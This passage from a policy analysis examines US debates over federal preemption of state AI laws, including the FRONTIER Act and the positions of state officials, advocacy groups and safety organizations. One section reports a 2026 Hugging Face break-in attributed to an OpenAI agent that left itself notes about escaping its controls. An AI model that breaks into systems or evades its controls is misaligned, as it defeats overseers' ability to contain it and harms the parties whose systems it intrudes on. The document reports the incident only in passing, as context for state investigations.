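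Past experience gives them reason to doubt such exemptions. Weiser pointed to the states' lawsuits over social media's effects on children's mental health. The companies are defending themselves with Section 230, a 1996 law that protects websites from liability for what their users post. In his view, Congress wrote that law in a very different time and for very different purposes. An AI company accused of deceiving the public about its safety testing could use a frontier clause as a similar defense. It would probably lose, since fraud law applies to everyone, but the argument could delay the case for a year or two. Congress could reduce this risk by expressly preserving state fraud, negligence and consumer claims, as the June draft did for common-law remedies.

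Frontier-only preemption would leave most states' existing laws intact, because only California, New York and Illinois have enacted frontier laws. Those three states would lose the main duties in their laws, and their attorneys general all signed the September letter. A state such as Ohio or Utah would lose the chance to pass a frontier law later.

**Federalism.** Some opponents think states should keep the power to regulate AI whatever Congress does. At a press conference on the House draft, Zephyr Teachout, a law professor at Fordham University, called preemption the part that made the bill "illegitimate as a democratic matter." No preemption clause, however narrow, would meet that objection. But few state officials have gone that far. The November 2025 signers offered to help write federal rules, the governors want a federal framework, and Weiser would let federal law replace state law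 in most areas. Most of these officials seem to have a strong presumption in favor of state authority that a good enough federal law could overcome.

State officials also argue that they see harm sooner than Congress does and can respond faster. Events in the summer of 2026 partly support this claim. Hugging Face reported the break-in on July 16, and by August 3 fifteen Republican attorneys general had written to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about it. The FRONTIER Act was still in committee in September. But a letter takes much less time than a law, and some state legislatures are slower than Congress. The Texas legislature, for example, normally meets only once every two years.

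A federal frontier law would address the complaint that Congress has not acted, but not the worry that it might act once and then leave the rules unchanged for a decade. A time limit on preemption would help, as would letting states act when the federal rules fall behind, but the FRONTIER Act has neither. It relies on the Commerce Department to update its requirements, and state officials who have spent a year fighting the administration over AI have little reason to trust the department to do so.

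### The objection that California sets everyone's rules

Supporters of preemption argue that letting states regulate AI allows a few large ones to set the rules for the whole country. A company will not give up California's market and can't easily train a separate model for each state, so it follows California's rules everywhere. Voters in Wyoming then live with decisions made by legislators they can't vote out.

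The argument against rule by large states is much stronger for frontier laws than for other state AI laws. A developer trains a model once and writes one safety framework for it, so a state rule on either affects the whole country. But a lender can give Colorado applicants a notice that it does not give in Wyoming, and a chatbot company can adjust some settings by state. The argument therefore supports frontier-only preemption more than broad preemption.

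In his letter, Bonta makes the usual reply that states try out policies that Congress later copies, and that California's rules have not driven the industry away, since 32 of the world's top 50 AI companies are based there. Both points are fair, and the FRONTIER Act itself borrows heavily from SB 53. But even if a rule is sensible and harmless to business, it is still unclear why one state should make it for the other 49.

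Weiser conceded more. He accepted that differing state laws could create a "patchwork quilt of obligations" and named Colorado's own law as an example of unnecessary cost. He argued that states should fix their bad laws, and that Congress should not block every state from protecting consumers just because some have done it badly. Congress can also end California's lead at any time by passing a good federal rule. That reply is persuasive against a moratorium, but in making it Weiser concedes most of the argument for pairing preemption with strong federal duties.

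Charles (2026) makes a different complaint in *Governors Admit They Don't Understand AI*, a commentary for the conservative site Townhall, criticizing the governors for demanding a role while admitting their limited understanding of the technology. Judging whether a lab's safeguards against biological weapons are adequate takes scarce expertise, and a federal body such as CAISI is better placed to hire it than fifty states are, but deciding whether a chatbot may hold sexual conversations with a twelve-year-old requires little knowledge of machine learning.

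### What state officials add to the coalition

Republican state officials gave senators of their own party a reason to vote against preemption. The 2025 moratorium needed only a simple majority, and Republicans held 53 seats, so four Republican defections would have defeated it if every Democrat opposed it. *Dozens of state attorneys general urge US Congress* (2025), a Reuters report carried by The Star, noted that the 99–1 vote came after state lawmakers and attorneys general of both parties had rallied against the measure. Nobody can show that their letters changed a particular vote, but Blackburn, whose change of position ended the compromise, came from a state whose Republican attorney general had signed the May letter and whose Republican governor had signed the ELVIS Act.

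These officials can also investigate and sue, which advocacy groups mostly cannot. In August, the fifteen Republicans led by Brenna Bird of Iowa wrote to OpenAI and told Altman to preserve all records of the break-in (Mack, 2026, *GOP AGs warn OpenAI's Altman to preserve records*), including notes that the agent had left itself about escaping its controls (Stan, 2026, *15 states put OpenAI on notice over the Hugging Face hack*). They also demanded that the company halt certain high-risk cybersecurity tests. Three weeks later, Alabama opened its own investigation (Alabama Attorney General's Office, 2026, *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman*). Alabama has no frontier law, so its investigation has to rest on other laws, most of which frontier-only preemption would leave in force.

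Attorneys general have also resisted preemption by federal agencies. When the Federal Communications Commission asked whether state AI laws might effectively prohibit telecommunications services, a group of attorneys general objected to the premise, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Opposes FCC’s Inquiry into State AI Preemption*. Weiser promised to sue if the administration withheld Colorado's federal funds over its AI law.

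New state AI bills put pressure on Congress, because each one that becomes law gives companies another reason to want a national standard. Levy reported that state legislators introduced more AI bills in 2026 than in 2025 despite Trump's executive order, and that Republicans wrote some of them. The Illinois frontier bill passed almost unanimously, so Republican legislators there voted for rules on catastrophic risk. Asked about Trump's threat, Edly-Allen said, "I don't know if you've met Illinois, but we're pretty independent." Frontier-only preemption would end this pressure on disclosure, audits and incident reports, which is one reason for safety advocates to ask for major concessions in return.

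Governors have defended states' right to pass frontier AI laws more reliably than they have supported strong ones. Newsom vetoed SB 1047, and Hochul signed the RAISE Act only after the legislature agreed to weaken it. Attorneys general do much of their work after a company has hurt someone, while safety advocates put more weight on audits and on limits before release. A lawsuit can compensate families and deter other companies, but it is a poor remedy for a catastrophe that kills thousands of people or bankrupts the company responsible.

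The September letter shows that some attorneys general now share the safety advocates' main fear. They quoted Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, putting the chance that AI could kill all humans within a decade at more than 10 percent. Nick Brown of Washington warned that inaction would lead to "potentially existential risks" (KIRO 7, *Wash. AG Nick Brown calls for checks on AI development from Congress*, 2026). Dan Rayfield of Oregon asked Congress for binding safety rules that would still let states pass their own (Oregon Department of Justice, *Attorney General Rayfield Urges Congress to Set Safety Rules for Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

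A frontier-only deal is awkward for safety advocates because the attorneys general who agree with them most about catastrophic risk are also the ones who have asked Congress to keep the state frontier laws. Most of the Republican officials have publicly defended other state laws, which such a deal would spare, but they have shown less interest in the federal safety rules that advocates would get in return.

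## What do child-safety, consumer, civil-rights and labor groups stand to lose?

Child-safety, consumer, civil-rights and labor groups would lose a great deal under broad preemption but very little under a clause as narrow as the FRONTIER Act's. They have won most of their protections against AI at the state level, and a federal frontier law would replace none of them. Most of these groups want any federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed, so they object in principle even to narrow preemption. But most of their arguments are about laws that frontier-only preemption would leave in place.

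The fullest statement of their case is Demand Progress' *Opposition to the Great American AI Act* (2026), a joint letter with more than 130 signatories opposing the June House draft. The signatories range from the Service Employees International Union to the National Center on Sexual Exploitation (NCOSE), which campaigns against pornography, and include Economic Security California Action, one of SB 53's sponsors. They thought some of the draft's federal rules were worth passing, but not in exchange for preemption.

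Few of these groups appear to have taken a public position on the FRONTIER Act since then, so their views on it must be inferred mostly from the tests they set for earlier offers.

### Child-safety groups

The best known of these groups is Common Sense Media, which reviews media and technology for families. Others include ParentsTogether Action, Fairplay and ParentsSOS, whose members have lost children to online harms. They want to protect state laws, including bans on sexual deepfakes and chatbot rules such as California's SB 243.

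They also want stricter laws than states have passed. A California bill, AB 1064, would have kept companies from offering AI systems that posed certain risks to children. According to the Demand Progress letter, critics said the bill would force companies to "modify how their underlying models are trained and evaluated". That argument might have worked in court under the June draft, but the FRONTIER Act's exemption for minors would defeat it.

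Child-safety groups have turned down offers meant to satisfy them. When Senators Blackburn and Cruz added an exemption for child online safety to the 2025 moratorium, Common Sense Media (2025) opposed the new wording and complained that the senators had written it "without our input". In March 2026 the White House proposed preempting state AI laws in its legislative framework. James Steyer, the group's founder, replied in Common Sense Media's *Statement on New White House Legislative Recommendations on AI* (2026) that Congress could set a floor but states should remain free to build on it.

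They have also fought preemption in bills written to protect children. The Senate passed the Kids Online Safety Act (KOSA) and a children's privacy bill, COPPA 2.0, 91 to 3 in 2024, but neither became law. When House committee leaders produced weaker versions that overrode state laws, Common Sense Media called them a "non-starter", and NCOSE (2025) asked the House to remove preemption from all 11 online child-protection bills before a subcommittee. StateScoop reported that Kate Ruane of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil-liberties group, gave a similar warning at a House hearing. A federal child-safety law will therefore not win these groups over if it protects children less than state law does.

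### Consumer and privacy groups

Consumer groups have the widest range of state laws to defend. When the National Consumers League opposed the Blackburn–Cruz compromise, it listed robocall restrictions, privacy rights and protections from discriminatory AI among the laws at risk. Issue One, a political-reform group, raised similar fears about the June draft in *Concerning New AI Bill Would Harm Our Children and Democracy*, including the loss of state laws on algorithmic price discrimination and on scams against older people. It predicted that the draft would wipe out dozens of laws, which is probably too many, because rules on prices and scams mostly govern the use of AI, which the draft left to the states.

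Public Citizen's *Obernolte-Trahan Bill Strips States Authority to Protect Consumers, Workers, and Children* (2026) called the June draft "a disastrous proposal that Big Tech is celebrating". In the Consumer Federation of America's *CFA Statement on the “Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026”* (2026), Ben Winters, the group's director of AI and data privacy, asked Congress to pass separate bills "rather than support or amend this bill". His list covered privacy, AI-generated scams, liability for dangerous chatbots, data centers and surveillance pricing (using personal data to set a price for each customer), but not frontier safety.

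But Public Knowledge, another consumer-oriented group, endorsed the FRONTIER Act after opposing the June draft. Narrowing the preemption clause can therefore win over at least some consumer advocates.

The **Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC)** has argued mainly about who has the power to preempt state AI laws for the past year. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) traces the argument from the day after Trump signed his December 2025 order, when EPIC's director, Alan Butler, called the order "exactly the opposite of what our country needs right now". A few days later, Butler wrote that a president has no authority to eliminate state laws or ban states from regulating AI.

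EPIC raised a similar objection with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which in July 2026 asked for comments on a proposed policy statement that federal law would impliedly preempt a law like Colorado's original AI Act to the extent that the two conflict. EPIC replied that the FTC "does not have the authority to preempt state law". The commission could answer that the preemption comes from the statute it enforces and that its statement only describes the effect.

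None of this is an argument against an act of Congress. EPIC's *Testimony on H.R. 8413, the SECURE Data Act*, which concerns a federal privacy bill, is a better guide to what EPIC would accept from Congress. EPIC wants a strong federal privacy law, and it spoke well of earlier negotiations in which both parties tried to write a bill "stronger than the strongest state law". It opposed the SECURE Data Act because that bill would set a national ceiling below even the weakest state law. EPIC therefore objects partly to how weak the federal rule is, and it might accept preemption if the rule were strong enough.

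Blocking preemption preserves states' power to protect people, but states can still weaken their own laws. When Colorado replaced its AI Act in May 2026, EPIC objected that the new version removed "many important safety and testing requirements".

### Civil-rights groups

The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, a large coalition, has joined the campaign for a federal floor. The Latino civil-rights group UnidosUS, the National Women's Law Center and the National Action Network signed the June letter against the House draft. These groups care most about state rules on automated decisions about jobs, housing, credit and medical care.

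These groups have already lost ground without any act of Congress. Colorado replaced its AI Act with a narrower law that dropped the duty of reasonable care against discrimination. A broad federal preemption clause could displace some of what remains, and would prevent other states from trying the stronger original version.

Federal policy is moving against civil-rights groups. In a proposed statement, the FTC warns companies that designing chatbots to avoid discriminatory outputs could break the federal ban on unfair or deceptive practices (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Child-safety groups can expect both parties to support some federal rule for children, but a federal rule on algorithmic bias might restrict attempts to correct bias if this administration helped to write it.

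ARI adds that existing discrimination law may not be enough because few companies intend to build a biased system, so a law that requires proof of intent will miss most of the harm. Some federal civil-rights laws allow claims based on unequal effects, but those claims still depend on evidence about the tool, and state documentation rules can help produce it.

### Labor unions

The AFL-CIO, a federation of 64 unions representing nearly 15 million workers, has opposed preemption since the 2025 moratorium. AFL-CIO (2025) told senators that the Blackburn–Cruz compromise was "dangerously worse" than the original, even though it lasted half as long. During the fight over the defense bill that November, AFL-CIO (2025) sent a letter asking House members to oppose any provision that would "ban or curtail" state guardrails on AI.

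Two union leaders rejected the June draft just as bluntly. In AFT's *Union Leaders Urge Congress to Reject the Great American AI Act*, Randi Weingarten, who leads a teachers' union with 1.8 million members, and Sara Nelson of the flight attendants' union wrote, "Hard no." They asked Congress to work on "real regulation" instead, so they did not oppose federal rules as such.

Unions want state limits on the use of AI to hire, fire, monitor and pay workers. AFL-CIO president Liz Shuler has campaigned for such laws with union leaders from California, Nevada, Iowa, Georgia and North Carolina, according to AFL-CIO's *Labor Leaders Call on State Governments to Protect Workers from AI*. ARI argues that these protections inevitably extend to model development, but a state can also regulate the employer, as Colorado's new law does by requiring notices and explanations.

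Performers' and writers' unions could lose state laws that restrict unauthorized AI replicas of people, including Tennessee's ELVIS Act, California's AB 1836 and Arkansas's HB 1071. The Writers Guild of America West and the National Association of Voice Actors signed the June letter that defended these three laws.

In return, the June draft would have created a federal hub to study AI's effects on workers, improved data on AI-related layoffs and protected whistleblowers, according to Roll Call. The unions did not think this was worth the loss of state power. The FRONTIER Act omits all three provisions, but it would also take away much less state power.

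The bill's wording might still worry a union lawyer. *The FRONTIER Act* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) exempts rules on the use of AI and gives consumer-protection, civil-rights, contract, criminal and privacy laws as examples, but not labor laws. The omission probably doesn't matter, because the list isn't exhaustive and a state law on AI in hiring would fall outside the bill's three preempted subjects anyway. The sponsors could also add the word "labor" without giving anything up.

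### Do they reject preemption or only its scope?

Few of these groups oppose federal AI rules altogether. In spring 2026, the Economic Policy Institute, a think tank close to labor, and the AFL-CIO Tech Institute helped lead a letter in which about 40 organizations asked Congress to set minimum protections that states could exceed. The Economic Policy Institute's *More than 40 organizations call on Congress to center workers* (2026) lists signers from civil-rights, consumer and labor groups. Two AI safety groups, Encode AI and the Future of Life Institute, also signed.

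A group that insists on a floor rejects every ceiling, including one limited to frontier safety. Other groups have set conditions that a ceiling might meet. The signers of the June letter described a demanding version of one-to-one preemption, writing that Congress should not remove state laws until it was ready to offer "far stronger protections" in each area where it would remove them.

| Group or letter | What it was answering | What it opposed | What it would accept |
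|---|---|---|---|
| Common Sense Media | White House framework, March 2026 | Preemption of state AI safety laws | A federal floor |
| Economic Policy Institute and others | White House framework and debate in Congress, spring 2026 | A federal ceiling | A federal floor centered on workers |
| Consumer Federation of America | June 2026 House draft | The whole draft | Separate bills on consumer harms |
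| Demand Progress and others | June 2026 House draft | The ban on state rules for model development | A floor, or far stronger federal protection in each area preempted |
| EPIC | Federal privacy bill, 2026 | A weak federal ceiling | A strong federal privacy law |
| Public Knowledge | FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | The broader clause in the June draft | The FRONTIER Act |

The FRONTIER Act comes closer to the June letter's condition than any earlier offer. Its licensed audits and emergency orders go beyond state law, but it would free some smaller developers from state duties without imposing equivalent federal ones. The signers also objected to states losing authority to act on frontier risks in the future, and many of them would probably still reject the bill.

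The signers of the June letter counted bioweapons and cyberattacks among their concerns, but their letter gave the most detail on sexualized chatbot conversations with children, deepfakes, and bias in hiring and medicine. A preemption clause that left state laws on those harms in place would give a parents' group or a union much less reason to spend time and money on defeating the bill.

Trahan has since moved toward what these groups want. On November 19, 2026, according to Broadband Breakfast, she published a summary of a revised plan that calls for "floor preemption", under which a state law would survive if it was more protective than the federal one. Companies could litigate whether a state law is more protective, but the plan would still meet the main demand of Common Sense Media and the unions, which no earlier preemption text did.

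### Why state law matters more to them

A federal frontier law would give safety advocates something in return for the state laws they lost, but it would contain no rule on chatbots and minors, biased hiring tools or consumer deception. Under broad preemption, a rejected job applicant could lose a state right to an explanation. The federal government would gain a report on bioweapon risk, which might be well worth having but wouldn't help the applicant.

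Harms-focused groups also have less reason to expect Congress to make up the loss later. During the 2025 fight, Common Sense Media pointed out that Congress had passed only one AI safety law. States have passed dozens of laws on deepfakes, chatbots and automated decisions.

A single federal agency could plausibly supervise the few companies that train frontier models. But thousands of employers, lenders, landlords and app makers use AI in ways that can hurt people, and a federal agency is unlikely to investigate most complaints about them. State attorneys general and state courts already handle many such cases.

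Unclear wording would also hurt harms-focused groups more. The signers of the June letter wrote that "preemption does not have to win in court to win," and the cost of litigation is their best argument against the June draft. But they overstated their case by denying that the draft was any narrower than the 2025 moratorium.

### The White House offer of June 2026

A week after the House draft appeared, news broke of a different bargain, aimed at people who care about children and artists. The White House was negotiating with key senators to block state AI regulation for three years, according to *White House offers to trade state AI preemption for federal online safety* (Stan, 2026), which drew on Axios reporting. In return, Congress would pass KOSA, federal age-verification rules and the NO FAKES Act, which would give people a federal right to control AI replicas of their voices and likenesses.

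Senator Blackburn was leading the effort to finish the text. The terms suited her because in 2025 she had wanted federal protections for children online to come before preemption. The NO FAKES Act also covers much of what the ELVIS Act covers, which she had wanted to save.

For child-safety groups, the offer was better than anything in the 2025 moratorium because it included KOSA, which they have sought for years. But KOSA is aimed mainly at social media. If the three-year block covered state chatbot laws, the groups would have gained a duty of care for social media platforms and lost some of the newest protections against AI companions. Their dispute with the House over KOSA also shows that they would have wanted the Senate's version, not just any bill with that name.

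Free-speech groups objected to the White House package, which combined KOSA with preemption. They argue that age verification in general burdens adults' speech and privacy too, because a site can't check children's ages without checking everyone's. KOSA has long divided critics of large technology companies. Fight for the Future (2025), a digital-rights group, regretted that division but said it had found "broad agreement" with parents' groups against preemption.

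Parents who had campaigned for KOSA kept asking for the bill without changes. Lau and colleagues reported that ParentsSOS urged Cruz and Cantwell in July to bring the Senate version to a committee vote with its duty of care and its protections for state law intact. This request left little room for a trade, though it was not a direct reply to the White House.

The same month, another family objected to a separate White House deal. The administration had backed a sextortion sentencing bill named after James Woods, who died by suicide at 17 after blackmailers targeted him on Instagram. In exchange, senators let Meta and Google send lower-level executives to a hearing instead of their chief executives. Woods's parents said the bill was "never intended to become a political bargaining chip".

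The talks had produced no law by the end of November 2026. KOSA was still waiting for a committee vote in July, and the main federal moves against state AI laws still came from the executive branch. The offer matters to safety advocates because it shows that other groups can also make a separate deal. None of its reported terms concerned catastrophic risk, so if senators had accepted it, child-safety groups and artists could have won federal laws while the state frontier laws stopped applying for three years with nothing in their place.

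### What polls show

Polls suggest that broad preemption is unpopular, but they are much less useful for judging a frontier-only deal. Common Sense Media's *New Poll Reveals Strong Bipartisan Opposition to Proposed Ban* reported an Echelon Insights survey that found opposition to the ten-year moratorium in both parties. The moratorium threatened child-safety, consumer and frontier laws together, so the survey can't show which of them voters most wanted to keep.

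The labor-led letter of spring 2026 cited slightly more relevant figures. It reported that 88 percent of Democrats and 79 percent of Republicans favored keeping existing rules for "AI security", while 63 percent of Democrats and 59 percent of Republicans wanted new regulations to protect society. The letter gave neither sample sizes nor the exact questions, and "AI security" could mean anything from stolen passwords to bioweapons. A more useful poll would ask the same voters whether they would give up a state chatbot law in return for federal rules on the most advanced models, and then whether they would give up a state frontier law for the same rules.

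## Which safety advocates would accept preemption, and how much of it?

Many safety advocates seem ready to tolerate preemption limited to frontier safety if the federal law is strong and takes effect before the state laws lapse. Few have argued for giving up more. Several safety groups opposed the June 2026 House draft because of its preemption clause. They responded much more favorably to the narrower FRONTIER Act, though hardly any explicitly accepted its remaining preemption clause.

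### Ball's model for a trade

The model for a broad trade came from outside the safety camp. Dean Ball had worked on AI policy in the Trump administration, and his main worry about state AI laws is that there will be too many. He proposed a federal bill on October 2, 2025, in *Be It Enacted*, a post in his newsletter Hyperdimensional.

Ball accepts that frontier models can help people carry out cyberattacks and engineer organisms, and he thinks the risk justifies modest rules. But he expects that detailed government rules for reducing that risk would cause more problems than they solve, so his bill would only require companies to disclose what they do.

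Companies that spend heavily on AI research would have to publish how they test for and reduce frontier risks. Developers of widely used language models would have to publish a model specification, which describes how they intend the model to behave, and explain how they identify children and what they change for them. The first requirement depends on spending, so it would cover Safe Superintelligence, a lab that spends large sums and plans to release no product until it has built superintelligence. The FRONTIER Act would put a lab with no sales in its lowest tier.

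In exchange, states could not enact certain laws aimed at AI developers for three years. Ball named four categories: algorithmic pricing, algorithmic discrimination, disclosure mandates and mental health. General laws on fraud, civil rights, privacy and negligence would still apply to AI, and a state could still regulate how its schools or therapists use it.

After three years the states would get their power back, while the federal duties would continue. Ball's terms were better for states than the FRONTIER Act's in having a time limit, but they covered far more subjects. Ball's summary describes a bar on new state laws and doesn't mention existing ones, so SB 53, which Governor Newsom had signed days earlier, might have survived. New York could not have enacted the RAISE Act that December, since it is largely a disclosure law. A state that wanted chatbot developers to adopt a suicide protocol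 would probably have had to wait too. Parents could have read a company's published description of its approach to children, but no rule would have set what that approach must be.

Ball told companies that this was "as modest a cost to bear" as they could hope for in exchange for preemption. Safety advocates had reason to agree that the burden on companies was modest.

### Leicht's case for a broad deal

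A week later, around October 9, 2025, Anton Leicht urged safety advocates to pursue a deal of this kind in *A Preemption Deal Worth Making*. The date is approximate because it comes from the sequel, *The Devil You Know*, which is dated October 16 in the archive of his newsletter, *Threading the Needle*, and refers to the first essay as a week old. When the first essay appeared, Congress had offered only preemption without frontier rules, and the Senate had rejected it.

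Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, was writing for both safety advocates and their usual opponents, accelerationists, who want AI to develop quickly with little regulation. He thought both groups understood the technology and were about to lose influence over it.

Leicht expected voters to care most about jobs and children as AI entered their lives. Politicians would respond with laws on those subjects, but few of those laws would make a catastrophe less likely. Child-safety groups and unions had joined AI safety advocates against the moratorium because it threatened everyone's laws. The groups and unions had much less reason to back a frontier rule when they could have a bill on their own issue.

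Some safety advocates hoped to add frontier provisions to more popular bills, for example by giving CAISI new powers in a child-safety law. Leicht thought negotiators would cut those provisions first. If a child-safety bill were close to passing and the industry demanded one concession, parents' groups would probably not risk the bill to save a clause about catastrophic risk.

Political money would add to the problem. Super PACs can spend unlimited sums on elections, and one called Leading the Future had started with $100 million from backers including the venture-capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Leicht imagined its staff phoning congressional offices with a list of safety groups to avoid. A member of Congress could drop those groups with little political risk, but could not easily shut out parents or unions. Child-safety groups and unions might then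 start holding meetings without the safety groups to avoid attracting the same opponents. He doubted that pro-safety donors could prevent this, because they could not protect every lawmaker and many lawmakers would prefer to keep AI money out of their races altogether.

He also advised against waiting for the 2026 midterms. The next Congress would not meet until January 2027, when AI would be more powerful and, he expected, a more partisan issue.

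Leicht proposed combining strong federal rules limited to frontier safety with somewhat broader preemption, which would cover frontier safety and other subjects on which state laws seemed likely to conflict. Safety advocates would have to leave their allies' issues out of the bill, since adding them would make it less attractive to the industry. Congress could address child safety in separate legislation. Leicht wanted the first talks to be held in private.

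He also wanted more from the federal side than Ball had offered. He argued that a federal copy of SB 53 would not be enough because the state law was in little danger at the time. His minimum was something like light testing of models before release, or light regulation of the companies as a whole. This left the two main supporters of a deal far apart. When Trump created a voluntary federal testing program in June 2026, Ball called the order a mistake that laid the groundwork for licensing models, according to Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far*. Since Ball objected even to voluntary testing, accelerationists who trusted the government less than he did were unlikely to accept mandatory testing.

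### Frontier-only and one-to-one preemption

Shakeel Hashim replied to Leicht and Ball later that October with *A deal not worth making*, in the newsletter Transformer. He would accept preemption too, but only on the subjects the federal law covered. He suggested federal transparency rules, a legal basis for CAISI and perhaps a testing program, in exchange for preemption on "just those issues."

Hashim thought safety advocates were in a stronger position than Leicht believed. Supporters of the moratorium had failed to find 50 votes in the Senate, and a later attempt would probably need 60. Every exemption that won over a Democrat was likely to lose a Republican. He also saw little evidence that Fairshake, the cryptocurrency super PAC that Leading the Future was copying, had swung elections, and he thought people had exaggerated its power. He warned that safety advocates would need their allies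 again in later fights.

Bullock reached a similar position from the legal side. In *AI Federalism* (2025), written as Republican leaders tried to attach preemption to the defense bill, he argued that Congress could not divide authority over AI between the states and the federal government all at once. He would prefer that Congress preempt state law one issue at a time.

Bullock, who calls himself "an AI safety guy," applied that view to the June 2026 House draft. He thought the draft was the best federal framework for frontier safety so far, but that it would do more harm than good if Congress passed it unchanged.

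Bullock's case for the federal half is that AI may pose grave national-security risks within ten years, perhaps within two, and only the federal government would have the staff, money and constitutional authority to respond. He argues that it should start building expertise now because it can't do so in a few months. Illinois's frontier law requires audits, but the companies choose and pay their auditors, and the law gives no state agency explicit power to write detailed rules for them. Bullock expects auditors to compete for business by being easy on their clients. States can't easily prevent this, but a federal licensing system could. He concedes that such a system would depend on a Commerce Department whose secretary, Howard Lutnick, has generally been skeptical of AI safety concerns.

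He thought the preemption clause outweighed these advantages. The draft put at risk child-safety laws with powerful supporters and gave those supporters no child-safety rules in return, which he said "makes no sense" as a political strategy. He also feared that the country would be stuck with rules written for the models of 2026, because Congress has found it far harder than states to pass AI laws.

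Leicht, by contrast, thought the June draft was worth supporting, according to Transformer, because it would start building the federal expertise that governing AI requires, while waiting for a Democratic Congress to write something better would lose time. He and Bullock agreed about what the federal government needed but disagreed about how much state law to give up for it.

Bullock predicted that "an overwhelming majority of the AI safety community" would probably support the draft or stay neutral if it clearly displaced only state laws on catastrophic-risk transparency, audits and incident reports. He expected some other opponents, including child-safety advocates, to do the same. He wrote this about a week after the government's June order against Anthropic's Fable model. He was in effect describing the bill that Obernolte and Trahan would soon introduce, so his prediction can be checked.

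### What safety organizations said about the two House bills

The Alliance for Secure AI, which lobbies for both state and federal safety laws, liked much of the June draft. Its chief executive, Brendan Steinhauser, praised the draft's focus on catastrophic risk and loss of control but said it did not justify preemption, Roll Call reported. He said a national standard "should protect at least as much as it preempts." He pointed to state laws on child safety and consumer protection, so he objected mainly to the breadth of the preemption clause. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* also reported that safety groups favored the draft's outside audits.

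Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) was more hostile. Its president, Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman from Oklahoma, called preemption a "generational mistake" that would turn a minimum standard into a maximum. Days before the draft appeared, ARI had started an ad campaign in Massachusetts urging Trahan to oppose a ban on state AI laws.

The tone changed in July, when Trahan's office published the friendliest reactions to the FRONTIER Act in *What They're Saying*, less than a week after the sponsors introduced it. Bullock called it "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced," in any jurisdiction. Leicht thought it was "actually worth going for." Nathan Calvin, general counsel of Encode, which had co-sponsored SB 53, called it "very much a step in the right direction" and said important issues remained. Caleb Knapp of the Alliance for Secure AI considered it imperfect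 but the strongest federal frontier bill so far.

The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), which works on auditing AI companies, also called the bill the strongest federal proposal so far. It asked Congress to clarify the audit rules and to leave state laws in force until their federal replacements were ready. Fathom, a group that promotes independent verification of AI, praised the bill's audit system without mentioning preemption. Both groups want outside auditing for its own sake, so their praise is weaker evidence about preemption than Encode's or the Alliance's.

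These statements partly support Bullock's prediction. The Alliance went from rejecting the June draft's exchange to praising the new bill, and nobody quoted in the release objected to frontier-only preemption as such. But Trahan's office chose the quotations, and people who praise a bill don't necessarily endorse every clause in it. Encode and AVERI both asked for changes, and neither promised to support the bill without them. The bill also appeared in the week when news of the Hugging Face break-in was spreading, which may have made safety advocates more eager for any federal law. The prediction also covered child-safety groups, most of which have not taken a public position.

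The FRONTIER Act lacks at least one improvement that safety advocates expected. A Trahan aide had told Hashim in June that the introduced version would require companies to do exactly what their auditors judged necessary, but the bill does not go that far. Its more favorable reception is therefore due more to the narrower preemption clause than to stronger powers over developers' safeguards, though the new emergency orders surely helped.

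In *Congress needs an AI framework now*, an August 2026 commentary for Fortune, Knapp argued that Congress should judge a framework by whether it improves oversight of advanced AI, "not on whether it resolves every question about federal-state authority." He thought that voters disliked preemption and that state laws were already converging on a national standard, which removed much of the need for it. He would clearly prefer a bill without preemption, but he did not make its removal a condition for supporting the FRONTIER Act, a position close to the neutrality Bullock predicted.

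### The groups that hold back

ARI remains the most prominent safety-minded critic of the FRONTIER Act. Carson welcomed the sponsors' changes but said the preemption clause still left "a serious hole in regulatory oversight." The clause would displace state laws immediately, while establishing the licensed auditors might take years. Its wording might cover state laws about AI's safety for patients and consumers, and the clause would never expire.

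Congress could fix all three problems with a delayed start, tighter wording and an expiration date. ARI did not say it would then support the bill, but it objects mostly to how the clause works, not to the idea of a federal standard for frontier safety. No change to the clause would resolve Carson's other complaint, that the bill would let a developer decide for itself whether a dangerous model's benefits justified releasing it, unless the government stepped in.

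The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a think tank, also worries about the delay. It warned in June that Congress could displace state law quickly, but that tests for loss of control and a body of certified assessors would take years to develop. AVERI's request responds to the same concern. Safety groups have most consistently asked that state laws stay in force until the federal ones are working. Companies would have to do little more than continue their existing duties for another year or two.

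Some safety groups have asked for a federal floor with no ceiling. Encode and the Future of Life Institute signed the spring 2026 letter that called for federal minimums that states could build on. In 2025, Encode had applauded 260 state lawmakers who urged Congress to reject any preemption in the budget bill. Calvin's later praise for the FRONTIER Act shows Encode is willing to work on a bill with a ceiling, but Encode has not publicly withdrawn its preference for a floor.

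The best argument for refusing even frontier-only preemption is that only state legislatures have passed frontier laws. Each later law added something or kept up the pressure, and Illinois's included the annual audit that New York had dropped. If Congress takes over the subject and then does nothing more, that progress stops. Hashim noted in June that preemption would force every future frontier rule through Congress, where safety advocates had yet to win anything.

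A year earlier, law professor Peter Salib made a related argument in *For AI Safety Regulation, a Bird in the Hand* (2025). Salib is skeptical of most AI regulation but thought the RAISE Act worth having. He advised people concerned about catastrophic risk to accept the state law on offer instead of waiting for a better federal one, because four years is a very long time in AI. He argued that Congress could still preempt state laws if they later became a mess. Salib expected no federal safety law soon, and Congress has not yet passed one. His argument is weaker now that three states have frontier laws and there is a serious federal bill, since the choice is no longer between a state law and nothing, but it still counts against giving up a working state law before the federal one has passed.

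| Person or group | State law they would give up | What they want for it |
|---|---|---|
| Leicht, October 2025 | Frontier rules and some other laws that might conflict | Strong federal frontier rules, with at least light testing |
| Hashim, October 2025 | Frontier rules only | Federal transparency rules, a legal basis for CAISI, perhaps testing |
| Bullock, on the June 2026 draft | Catastrophic-risk transparency, audit and incident-reporting rules | Strong federal rules on the same subjects |
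| AVERI, July 2026 | Probably the same, once federal rules are ready | Clearer audit rules |
| Alliance for Secure AI, August 2026 | Would rather give up none, but praises the FRONTIER Act | Better federal oversight of advanced AI |
| Encode, July 2026 | Not stated; earlier asked for a floor | Further changes to the FRONTIER Act |
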